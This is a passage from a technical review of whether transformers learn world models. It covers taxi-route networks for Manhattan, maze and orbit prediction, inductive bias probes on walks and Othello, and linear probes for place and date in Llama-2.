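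The metrics can also penalize networks trained on shortest paths for predicting those paths accurately. Most legal moves don't lie on the shortest path to a given destination, so a perfect predictor of these routes would give those moves a probability of zero and miss many of the continuations that distinction recall counts. For these networks, low recall shows that they didn't learn which moves are legal in general, but it doesn't show that they predict their training data badly.

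### Flyovers and detours

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and built a street map to fit them. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and uses real streets wherever a route is legal. Where a route contains an illegal move, the algorithm adds the false street that lets the route continue for as long as possible. Even for the network trained on random walks, the resulting map contains streets labelled northwest that run east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

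A network with a perfect map might still occasionally write down a wrong move. To test whether such slips could explain the network's mistakes, the researchers took correct routes and changed random moves in them to match the network's overall error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much closer to Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the network's routes. They took this as evidence that the network's mistakes come from an incoherent map.

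To test rerouting, they then replaced the network's move, with a fixed probability at each step, by another legal move that still left a way to reach the destination. For the network trained on shortest paths, replacing 1 percent of moves with random ones reduced the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 percent, and replacing 10 percent reduced it to 8 percent. The network trained on random walks still completed 74 percent of its routes when three quarters of its moves were replaced with random ones, and 51 percent when each of those replacements was the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability.

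### A map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same network, the one trained on random walks, and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations at that intersection over many rides and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a direction in the residual stream. At layer 18 of 48, for 99.6 percent of intersections, comparing the activations with these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90 percent of the time.

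To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its goal and should go north. From the intersection one block west of the goal, it should go east instead. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's real intersection, added the direction for the one west of the goal, and checked whether the network's move changed to east. Across 200 such scenes, the network made the right move for the new position 93 percent of the time. It did so 8 percent of the time when they used the directions of random intersections, and never without an edit.

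The network also represents where the streets lead. When Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's direction and then supplied a move, the direction that grew most belonged to the correct next intersection for 76.6 percent of streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3 percent. Probes that predicted the next intersection from the activations were right 89.2 percent of the time for starting points they hadn't been fitted on. On Andreas's scale this is more than a static map, because it includes how each move changes the state.

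The network retrieves its own earlier estimates of the taxi's position and updates them, rather than recounting all the moves from the origin each time. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing those estimates cut the accuracy of the current position from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Erasing all but the last six cut it only to 91.7 percent.

A separate two-dimensional part of the activations encodes the bearing from the taxi to its goal, with a typical error of 18 degrees. Setting it to a chosen bearing made the taxi travel roughly that way. Removing it left more than 99 percent of moves legal, but for goals 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that reached the goal fell from 94 to 23 percent. The network identifies legal moves mainly from the intersection directions and ranks them mainly by the bearing.

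### How the network loses its place

If the map is accurate, something else must explain the illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues attribute them to superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. The residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to each other, but there are about 4,500 intersections, each with its own direction. The network packs these directions more tightly than it has to, with 90 percent of the variation in 244 dimensions. The angle between each direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees.

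Directions that aren't at right angles interfere. Let $u_T$ be the direction of the true intersection and $w$ the strength with which the network marks it. Everything else in the activations, $r$, is at right angles to $u_T$. The true intersection then scores $w$, while another intersection $n$, at an angle $\theta$ to it, scores $w\cos\theta + r\cdot u_n$. The wrong intersection comes out ahead when

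$$r\cdot u_n > w(1-\cos\theta)$$

When the mark is strong, only an intersection with a very similar direction can overtake the true one. In the harmless slips that Beckmann and colleagues recorded, the median strength was 360 and the median cosine was 0.65, so the disturbance $r\cdot u_n$ had to exceed about 126. In a group of cases that ended in an illegal move, the median strength was only 171, and a disturbance of about 157 was enough for an almost unrelated intersection, with a cosine of 0.08, to overtake the true one. These medians come from separate measurements, so the calculations are approximate, but they show that a disturbance of similar size can do far more damage when the mark is weaker.

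Many slips are harmless because the network tends to represent intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. Vafa and others found in 2025 that sequence models tend to group states in this way. If the network confuses two corners that both allow only north and east, its next move is still legal, and it can then use its earlier position estimates to correct the mistake. Affordance packing also helps explain the high score for legal moves, since the network can choose a legal move without identifying the taxi's exact position.

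The reconstruction test put the network in situations that were rare in training. The pairs of intersections in the test were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Only 0.1 percent of positions in ordinary rides are at least 60 moves from the start with at least 20 moves still to go. In the test, 5.4 percent were, and these positions accounted for 57 percent of the rides that left the street map. The mark for the current position becomes much weaker at such positions. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the disturbance but kept the mark, the probability of an illegal move fell by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the type of failure.

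This suggests an answer to Vafa and colleagues' check with altered routes. In those routes, the moves after an error still fit the real next corner, so the algorithm can usually repair the route with a short false street. A network that has lost track of its position may continue as if from a different part of Manhattan, and the algorithm then has to draw a false street to a corner where the remaining moves fit. The check makes random errors an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the network has a good map and a bad estimate of its position.

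Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression score measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the shared intersection was correctly represented in the network's activations after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. In another experiment, they kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. 98.3 percent of the pairs passed when the destination was at most four moves away, but only 16.7 percent passed when it was more than 60 moves away. The network's representation of its location was correct at the shared intersection and became inaccurate later, as the route continued.

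In a final test, the researchers added the direction for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides that stayed on the street map rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, the share of completed detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The network can therefore use its map when it has the right position. But more than a quarter of the detours still failed, so losing track of its position may not be the network's only problem. The added direction, whose strength was fixed, may also have been too weak to overcome the disturbance in some cases.

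### What survives of the original finding

The network trained on random walks has a world model in the sense used here, because it represents the state and uses it to choose moves. It doesn't recover the automaton in Vafa and colleagues' sense, because it accepts illegal moves on long and unfamiliar routes. Both conclusions can be true because a network can produce incoherent routes without having an incoherent internal map. The practical warning still holds, since a map of Manhattan drawn from this network's routes would include streets that don't exist.

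Much more of the original finding holds for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to them and to a narrower network that Teoh and colleagues had trained on the same random walks.

| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Next intersection read by probes | Rides that stay on the street map | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
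| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, narrower network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |

The 12.7 percent figure counts only intersections that pass a strict threshold, using averaged activations. A linear probe fitted to the same network identified the taxi's position with 92.3 percent accuracy, similar to what Vafa and colleagues had found, so the network does contain information about where the taxi is. However, editing its activations along the probe's directions moved the taxi in only 20.5 percent of scenes, compared with 35.5 percent for the averaged directions and 2.5 percent without an edit. The network therefore makes little use of the position information, at least in the form that the probe reads.

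Both networks trained on shortest paths represent compass direction, with typical errors of 23 to 26 degrees. Directional information, combined with patterns learned from common routes, may be enough to produce a shortest path most of the time. Reliance on the two would also explain why these networks fail so quickly after a detour.

### Exploring and travelling to a goal

The type of route seems to matter more than the amount of training. The network trained on noisy shortest paths has the same design as the larger network trained on random walks, and it processed more tokens (about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion, counting repeats). A random walk eventually enters an intersection from every side and leaves by every exit, so a network that keeps similar corners apart will predict it better. Shortest paths omit most of these combinations of entrance and exit. More training does seem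 to help a network use its map reliably, since the narrower network went through the same random walks six times and lost its place about a third as often as the larger one.

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared exploration and goal-directed training on four-by-four grids of points. The points in every grid had new random names, so a network couldn't memorise one map as the Manhattan networks could, and had to build a map from the walk it had just read. One network learned to predict the steps of random walks. Another read a walk that visited each of the 16 points once and learned to output the shortest path between two of them.

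The exploring network predicted the next step correctly 98.3 percent of the time on five-by-five grids, which it had never seen. The goal-directed network found the shortest path every time in its usual setting. It did so only 3.6 percent of the time when it had to cross a five-by-five grid from edge to edge, and never when the introductory walk had a different length.

Baumgartner and colleagues then set the activations for all past directions to zero, from a chosen layer onward, and tested whether the exploring network could complete loops of 4 to 12 steps. It almost always failed when they started in the early layers, but it was always right when they started at layer 8 of 12. By then it had combined the moves into a position and no longer needed them. The goal-directed network depended on the past directions at every layer, as if it were still retracing the path.

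Further training with random walks as introductions improved the goal-directed network on larger grids but did not remove this dependence. The network received the walks as input but was not trained to predict them, since the loss covered only the shortest path. It also started from the weights of the earlier goal-directed network and may have kept that network's method. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of exploratory data from the effect of training to predict it.

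Networks trained to solve mazes show that goal-directed training can produce a map when the task requires one. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), a transformer reads a list of all connections between neighbouring cells, a start and a target, and then writes the path. The two best networks solved 96.6 and 94.3 percent of their mazes. Attention heads in the first layer gathered each connection into the activations at the semicolon that follows it in the list. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features for individual connections. This second network rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list.

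Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make the network draw its path through what had been a wall. Switching a feature off was less effective, possibly because the network relies more on signs that a passage is open than on signs that it's closed. One of the two networks failed on lists longer than those in its training data, but adding a connection by switching on a feature worked in 35 percent of cases, even when the equivalent longer list would have made the network fail. Like the taxi network, it could use a representation that it couldn't build from the input. The finding is less surprising than a map of Manhattan, though, because the input lists every connection.

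High accuracy on maze steps that only follow a corridor would also be poor evidence that a network plans. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) includes a network trained on mazes in which only the first step of the path requires a choice. The same work found that a linear probe could recover a whole maze from the activations at a single token, but Spies and colleagues report that it could not isolate features that the network used. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) infers that a transformer may represent a maze and still plan badly, and proposes training the network to predict several steps ahead.

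### Predicting more than the next token

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a different kind of prediction. Let $h_t$ be the transformer's final activations after token $t$. A small helper network receives $h_t$ and the next token, and has to predict $h_{t+1}$. The training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{state}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}}$$

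Here $L_{\text{next}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $L_{\text{state}}$ measures how far the predicted activations are from the real ones, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the token probabilities computed from the predicted activations differ from those computed from the real ones. Training treats the real $h_{t+1}$ as a fixed target, which discourages the network from lowering the loss by making all its activations alike. After training, the transformer works without the helper.

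Teoh and colleagues prove that if both the token predictions and the state predictions are perfect, $h_t$ is a belief state, like $b$ in the random sequences described earlier. The output layer and the helper can then take turns to compute the probability of any continuation from $h_t$ alone. In an ordinary transformer, $h_t$ is not guaranteed to be a belief state, because the transformer can also attend to earlier positions.

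However, the proof does not show that $h_t$ leaves out irrelevant information. A network that copied its entire history into $h_t$ would satisfy the theorem and could still represent two routes to the same corner differently. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces a compact state.

Results on Manhattan random walks were cautiously positive. By one measure, the number of dimensions the final activations effectively use fell from 160 with ordinary training to 53, while compression rose from 0.65 to 0.71. With random detours, the share of valid routes rose from 85 to 95 percent. Training the network to predict the next several tokens directly gave the same result on detours and a similar number of dimensions (58), but compression was only 0.64.

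Beckmann and colleagues retested two of these networks with harder detours and found smaller differences. Next-state prediction raised the share of completed detours from 77.5 to 78.5 percent and compression from 0.52 to 0.56. The clearest gain was for streets, where probes identified the next intersection 94.8 percent of the time instead of 81.9, which makes sense because the street determines the next state. But when the researchers added an intersection's direction and supplied a move, the correct next intersection was among the top five for only 17.5 percent of streets with next-state prediction, compared with 39.7 percent after ordinary training. They suspect this test is too artificial for the narrower networks because it supplies only one past position.

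Predicting several tokens ahead can also teach a network false connections. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. The data never include a step from A to D, but training a small linear model on the state two steps ahead strengthened that link, because C and D both lead to E. In larger networks trained on an artificial street map, predicting four steps ahead instead of one raised the average probability of an illegal shortcut from about 2 to 13 in 100,000. Zhong and colleagues reduced this to 8 in 100,000 by also training the network to make its predicted activations closer to those it computes later on the real route.

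They then trained networks on the Manhattan shortest paths. Compression was 0.108 with ordinary training, 0.114 when the network predicted eight tokens ahead, and 0.143 with the correction added. Distinction recall did not improve. In Vafa and colleagues' networks, all trained on the ordinary next-token objective, compression was 0.10 for shortest paths and 0.50 for random walks. Changing the routes therefore raised compression much more than changing the objective has so far.

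## A network trained on planetary orbits

Three of the researchers who tested the taxi networks later asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits also learns the law of gravity. Orbits suit this question because there are two well-known ways to predict them, and only one involves forces.

### Two ways to predict the same orbit

Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Anyone who knows the ellipse, and how the planet's speed varies along it, can predict the planet's position by continuing along the curve. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. A star of mass $m_2$ pulls a planet of mass $m_1$ at distance $r$ with a force

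$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. The force changes the planet's velocity, and repeating this calculation over many short steps traces out the orbit.

Suppose a planet circles the Sun at distance 1, in units where $G$ times the Sun's mass is also 1, and we observe it every 0.2 units of time. With the Sun at $(0, 0)$, its last two positions were $(0.980, -0.199)$ and $(1, 0)$. Kepler's method is to notice that all the past positions lie on a circle and move the planet round by the same angle again, to $(0.980, 0.199)$. In Newton's method, the planet would repeat its last move if there were no gravity and arrive at $(1.020, 0.199)$. Gravity pulls it $0.2^2 \times 1 = 0.04$ towards the Sun, which also gives $(0.980, 0.199)$. For any position $\mathbf{r}_t$ and a short time step $\Delta t$, the rule is

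$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\, \frac{G m_2}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,\mathbf{r}_t$$

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same predictions as long as nothing disturbs the orbit, but only Newton's law can be used to work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. On Andreas's scale, that makes Newton's law a simulator and Kepler's ellipses an orrery.

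### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence lists the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals. Each coordinate is rounded to one of 7,000 values, and each value has its own token. The network's predictions on new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

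The researchers then fine-tuned the network (continued its training on a new task) to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied 1 percent of the true forces as labels. The network predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger version, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression on five samples of its predictions, which they call galaxies. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

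| Predictions from | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| Network, galaxy 1 | $\dfrac{r\,\big(1.45+\sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))\big)}{1+m_2 r}$ |
| Network, galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Network, galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Network, galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Network, galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |
| Oracle, all five galaxies | $m_1 m_2/r^2$ |

The oracle is a simple program that receives the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicts a force from the two labelled cases with the most similar states. Its success shows that the labels were good enough for a learner given the true state to recover Newton's law.

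However, the oracle knows each planet's mass, which the network can't infer from the positions because it has almost no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled forces from every test orbit. They got better evidence than the five galaxies by training a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The movements of such pairs reveal both masses, but the formula was still wrong ($m_1/e^r$).

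They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each galaxy. But the galaxies are random samples from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If five such samples give five unrelated formulas, the more likely explanation is that no short formula fits the predictions.

Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly on a small test. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing forces. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces, so the test was whether they would recognise Newton's law in the data, not whether they knew it.

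### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state. To test more of them, Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe. It tests how a network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples, whereas the probes described so far read activations.

Take a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and at each step moves right, moves left or stays put. A network has learned to predict such walks. The probe then works as follows:

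1. Choose the state that the network is supposed to have learned, here the walker's position.
2. Toss a coin for each position to give it the label 0 or 1. "Right" and "right, left, right" both end at position 2, so they get the same label.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on 100 labelled examples.
4. Record the copy's predictions for walks that weren't among the examples.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all, and compare the predictions for pairs of walks.

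Let $\phi(x)$ be the state after sequence $x$, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ the prediction of the copy that learned from dataset $D$. The two scores are

$$\text{respecting} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big)$$

Two different positions get the same coin-toss label half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. A network that gives every walk the same answer respects the state perfectly but doesn't distinguish any states.

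An orbit's state is a list of continuous numbers, so the labels were weighted sums of those numbers instead of coin tosses. Vafa and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of an oracle that learned directly from the state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

A network could represent the state accurately and still score badly. Its activations also contain other information, such as which moves came when, and a copy of the network can fit 100 labels by using any of it. The probe therefore measures what a network relies on when it learns a new task, which matters to anyone who wants to adapt the network.

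### Walks on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues ran this version of the probe on five kinds of network, including the LSTM, an older recurrent design, and Mamba-2, a newer design that also carries a fixed-size summary forward. After training on next-token prediction, every network's top prediction was legal more than 99 percent of the time for both walks and Othello. The table gives scores for three of the networks with and without that training.

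| Network | Walks, respecting | Walks, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |

Scores were higher on shorter lines, and the transformer consistently did worse than the other models. In Othello, after learning to predict moves, the transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike and was worse at telling different boards apart.

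Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the transformer did learn a lot about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to tell which colour has more discs. The transformer got 95.6 percent right if it had first learned to predict moves and 75.4 percent if it hadn't. Learning to predict moves first also improved its results on two similar tasks.

They argue that networks with better probe scores do better on these tasks, and report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, without signs, with a ratio that combines the two scores. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. These are the same sizes as theirs but negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. One untrained network has a far higher ratio than the rest, but the correlations stay negative without it. For Othello, at least, the probe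 seems a poor guide to how useful a network's knowledge of the board will be.

### Boards with the same legal moves

The more convincing result is that the networks often confuse boards that have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board after a sequence of moves. The boards it produced often had errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board.

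They then split the score for distinguishing states by whether the two states allow the same next moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards that allow the same next moves and 0.63 on pairs that allow different ones. All five kinds of network scored lower on pairs with the same next moves, for walks as well as for Othello. On the five-position line, the three middle positions allow the same moves, and networks tended to treat them alike.

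This closely resembles the affordance packing in the taxi network and fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that an Othello network represents squares less well when they don't affect the next move. It also suggests that the networks learned a coarser version of the true state rather than something unrelated to it.

### Smoother coordinates and a shorter window

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the orbit network failed to learn forces, starting with how it represents positions. Each of the 7,000 values of a coordinate starts training with its own random list of numbers, called an embedding, so the network has no initial information about which values are close together. In the trained network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. When the probe's output was plotted for the points of a circular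 orbit, they formed four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't calculate $1/r^2$ if it can't work out distances. This may explain some of the trouble, but the same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must be able to recover much of what the embeddings leave unclear.

In experiments on simple waves, the embeddings formed a better map when the network had more data or fewer possible values to learn. According to a formula fitted to the results, doubling the number of values requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate.

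Vafa and colleagues tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network robust to such errors. It then predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens, for every amount of data tested.

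Even so, the force didn't appear clearly in the activations until the researchers also limited how many past positions the network could use. They probed for both the force and properties of the ellipse, such as its length and width.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the ellipse | $R^2$ for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted better, probably because an error in one position matters less when a network can use a hundred positions. The training objective rewards only accurate prediction, so it favours fitting an ellipse when both methods are available.

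### What a few positions already contain

As discussed earlier, Takens's theorem is a reason to be cautious about probes, because a network's recent inputs can already contain the state. Suppose we know a planet's orbit but not where on it the planet is, and we can measure only its horizontal position. A single measurement usually fits two places, one where the planet is moving left and one where it is moving right. We can tell which is correct from the next measurement.

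For a state of $n$ numbers, $2n+1$ such measurements are almost always enough. *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings* (2026) explains that this is possible because the parts of the state influence each other, so the hidden parts affect the one we measure.

The number $2n+1$ has a geometric explanation. The planet's place on a known orbit is one number, so $n = 1$ and the theorem requires three measurements. If we plot each set of three as a point in space, the point traces a closed loop as the planet goes round. A loop on a flat sheet of paper may cross itself, and at a crossing two different states give the same measurements. In three dimensions, a slight shift of the loop can remove the crossing.

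"Almost always" excludes some special cases. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting, mentions measuring at intervals of exactly one period, which gives the same reading every time. Symmetry can also cause trouble, because horizontal positions alone can't distinguish an unknown orbit from its mirror image.

Liu and colleagues' network gets both coordinates at each step, so it needs fewer measurements than the number the theorem guarantees is enough. The last two positions give the planet's current position and approximate velocity. Since every star in their data has the same mass, position and velocity determine the rest of the orbit, including its ellipse. The ellipse and the planet's position on it also determine the velocity, except for which way the planet travels around it. The Keplerian and Newtonian networks therefore have access to nearly the same state. Neither a state nor a world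 model in the basic sense has to include the force.

The force does meet the condition that a world model be learned, because no weighted sum of the two input positions gives it. Whether it is emergent is less clear. Li and colleagues' condition asks whether a simple function could recover it from the output, and the next position alone isn't enough. But rearranging Newton's rule gives

$$\text{acceleration} \approx \frac{\mathbf{r}_{t+1}-2\mathbf{r}_t+\mathbf{r}_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

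This is a weighted sum of the output and the two inputs. In the circular orbit example, it gives a pull of 0.997 towards the Sun, compared with the true value of 1. If the network's activations still contain the two past positions after it computes the next one, a linear probe can find the acceleration, and with it the force, even if the network never calculates gravity separately.

This can't explain the whole result, because the probes also recovered the strength of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions. The approximation also fails when a planet passes close to the Sun. On the tightest orbit in Liu and colleagues' data, it gives only about a fifth of the true pull at the closest point. So the network probably computes something like $1/r^2$. But with only two positions as input, it has almost no other way to predict the next one, so finding the force is less surprising than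 in a network that could have used the ellipse. Fitting the same probe to just the two inputs and the network's output would show how much of the 0.999 comes from a weighted sum of positions.

The reply also doesn't answer Vafa and colleagues' main question, because it uses probes, whereas they tested transfer to a new task. Liu and colleagues suspect that a Newtonian network would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they didn't test this. One test would be to knock a planet onto a new orbit halfway through a sequence. After two more observations, the Newtonian network would no longer receive any positions from the old orbit, while the Keplerian one might still fit a single ellipse to positions from both orbits.

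A window of two positions also wouldn't work for the original network, which was trained on solar systems with stars of different masses. Two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly the star pulls, so the network would need at least a third.

### Reading the force without fine-tuning

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) attribute Vafa and colleagues' result to the test rather than the network. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze its weights and fitted a linear probe to predict the force. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. When they fine-tuned the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation fell to 0.05.

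They found that fine-tuning had changed the deeper layers most, and that speed and distance from the star had become harder to read from those layers. They attribute this to narrow data. Every star in the fine-tuning set they reproduced had the same mass, so the network could fit the labels without keeping everything it had learned about orbits. This criticism applies to the test on our own solar system, but it applies less well to the larger test, for which Vafa and colleagues describe drawing the stars' masses from between half and five times the Sun's.

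Internò and colleagues also say that they recovered the inverse-square law from the frozen network, which overstates the result. Their best formula is $0.1/r^2$ plus a remainder made of sines, and in their simplest one, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, the force grows with distance. The probe's correlation was only about 0.4 for Venus. It was about 0.8 for Uranus, but the predicted strength was off by around 70 percent. The network therefore contains useful information about the force, but a linear probe can't recover an accurate version of Newton's law from it. A comparison with an untrained network would show how much of that information comes from learning to predict orbits.

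Accurate probes also don't show that a network predicts changes correctly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) used a planning program to control a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They gave the program the exact state and added noise only to its predictions of how the state would change. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the program controlled the cart worse as the noise increased.

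Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues edited a network's internal representation of force to see whether the next predicted position changed accordingly. Such interventions provided the best evidence for the maps in the Othello and taxi networks.

### Forces that should point at the star

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) returned to fine-tuning in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* and measured the direction of the force separately. They trained networks on 100,000 simulated orbits, far fewer than in the original study, and fine-tuned them on 25 labelled forces per orbit. They scored the networks by the cosine between the predicted and true directions. An ordinary next-token network averaged 0.337 on the planets of our solar system.

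The low score is informative because the direction of the force doesn't depend on the law of gravity. The force on a planet points at the star, and the input contains both positions, so subtracting one from the other gives the direction. A network that gets this wrong after fine-tuning has failed at something much simpler than Newton's law. Coarse embeddings, damage from fine-tuning and too few labels could each be responsible. Poor force predictions are therefore weak evidence about whether a network has learned gravity in particular, but they are still a real problem for anyone adapting the network to a new task in physics.

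Christou and colleagues raised the score to 0.544 by expressing the planet's position relative to its star, so that the network doesn't have to subtract the star's position itself, and by adding a loss for predicting how the activations for a planet change as it moves. Without further fine-tuning, the network also scored higher on more elongated orbits (0.508 compared with 0.308) and on stars of twice the mass (0.413 compared with 0.271). These results come from a single pretraining run.

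The network with the best force directions predicted orbits less accurately than one that instead used the distances and relative motion between bodies. When the networks had to continue an orbit for 128 steps from their own predictions, their average squared errors were 0.140 and 0.063, respectively. The ordinary network's error was 1.08, though this varied widely between training runs. Its error fell to 0.144 when it was trained with labels to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as the next token, even though it didn't use the angular momentum output when predicting the orbit.

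## Large language models trained on text

Researchers know the full state behind every sequence from a board game or a simulated solar system, but nobody can write down the full state behind a newspaper. Studies of ordinary language models therefore test whether the model represents a few checkable facts, such as where a city is or what is left in a chest. Text also raises a problem that Othello records don't, because people tend to mention nearby things together, and so word counts alone contain a good deal of information about the world.

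### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from language models. They ran tens of thousands of names through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations.

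| Names | $R^2$, 7 billion weights | $R^2$, 70 billion weights | Error, 70 billion | Error with the whole region or period held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.911 | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 26.2% | 43.3% |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.785 | 0.835 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
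| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 18.2% | 20.0% |

The error for each name is the percentage of other names whose predicted positions lie closer to its true place or date than its own prediction does, so random guessing gives 50 percent. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Prompting the model for the coordinates before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the predictions worse. The smaller Pythia models, trained on 300 billion tokens compared with Llama-2's 2 trillion, did much worse.

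Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe can predict places' coordinates well from a model's activations even if the model doesn't represent where those places are. For example, a model might have one direction in its activations for "is in France", another for "is in Japan", and one for each other country. A probe can weight each direction by the latitude of the middle of that country, and will then predict that latitude for every town in the country. The probe would have learned the latitudes from its training labels, while the model would represent only which country each town is in.

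The last column of the table shows a test of this. When the researchers left out a whole country, the probe could not learn a weight for it. The error more than doubled but stayed well below 50 percent. The probe typically put the missing country in the right direction from the average place, but at the wrong distance. The researchers call this weak evidence for a real map, since the model could also have directions for larger regions, such as "is in Europe". The evidence is stronger for dates, where leaving out a century or a decade made little difference.

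They also looked for single units that track place or time. One unit in the smallest Llama-2 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its value and had the model continue a sentence saying that a work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed with the value. Setting a "space" unit to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" at the end of a phrase about one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. These units therefore affect the output, but zeroing the time units mostly hurt predictions of album and song titles, which suggests that they do more than store a date. No one changed the model's representation of a city's location and checked whether its neighbours, climate and time zone changed to match. Emneby and colleagues' edits of birth years failed in the same model, which is a reason not to assume that this would work.

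### A map from a table of counts

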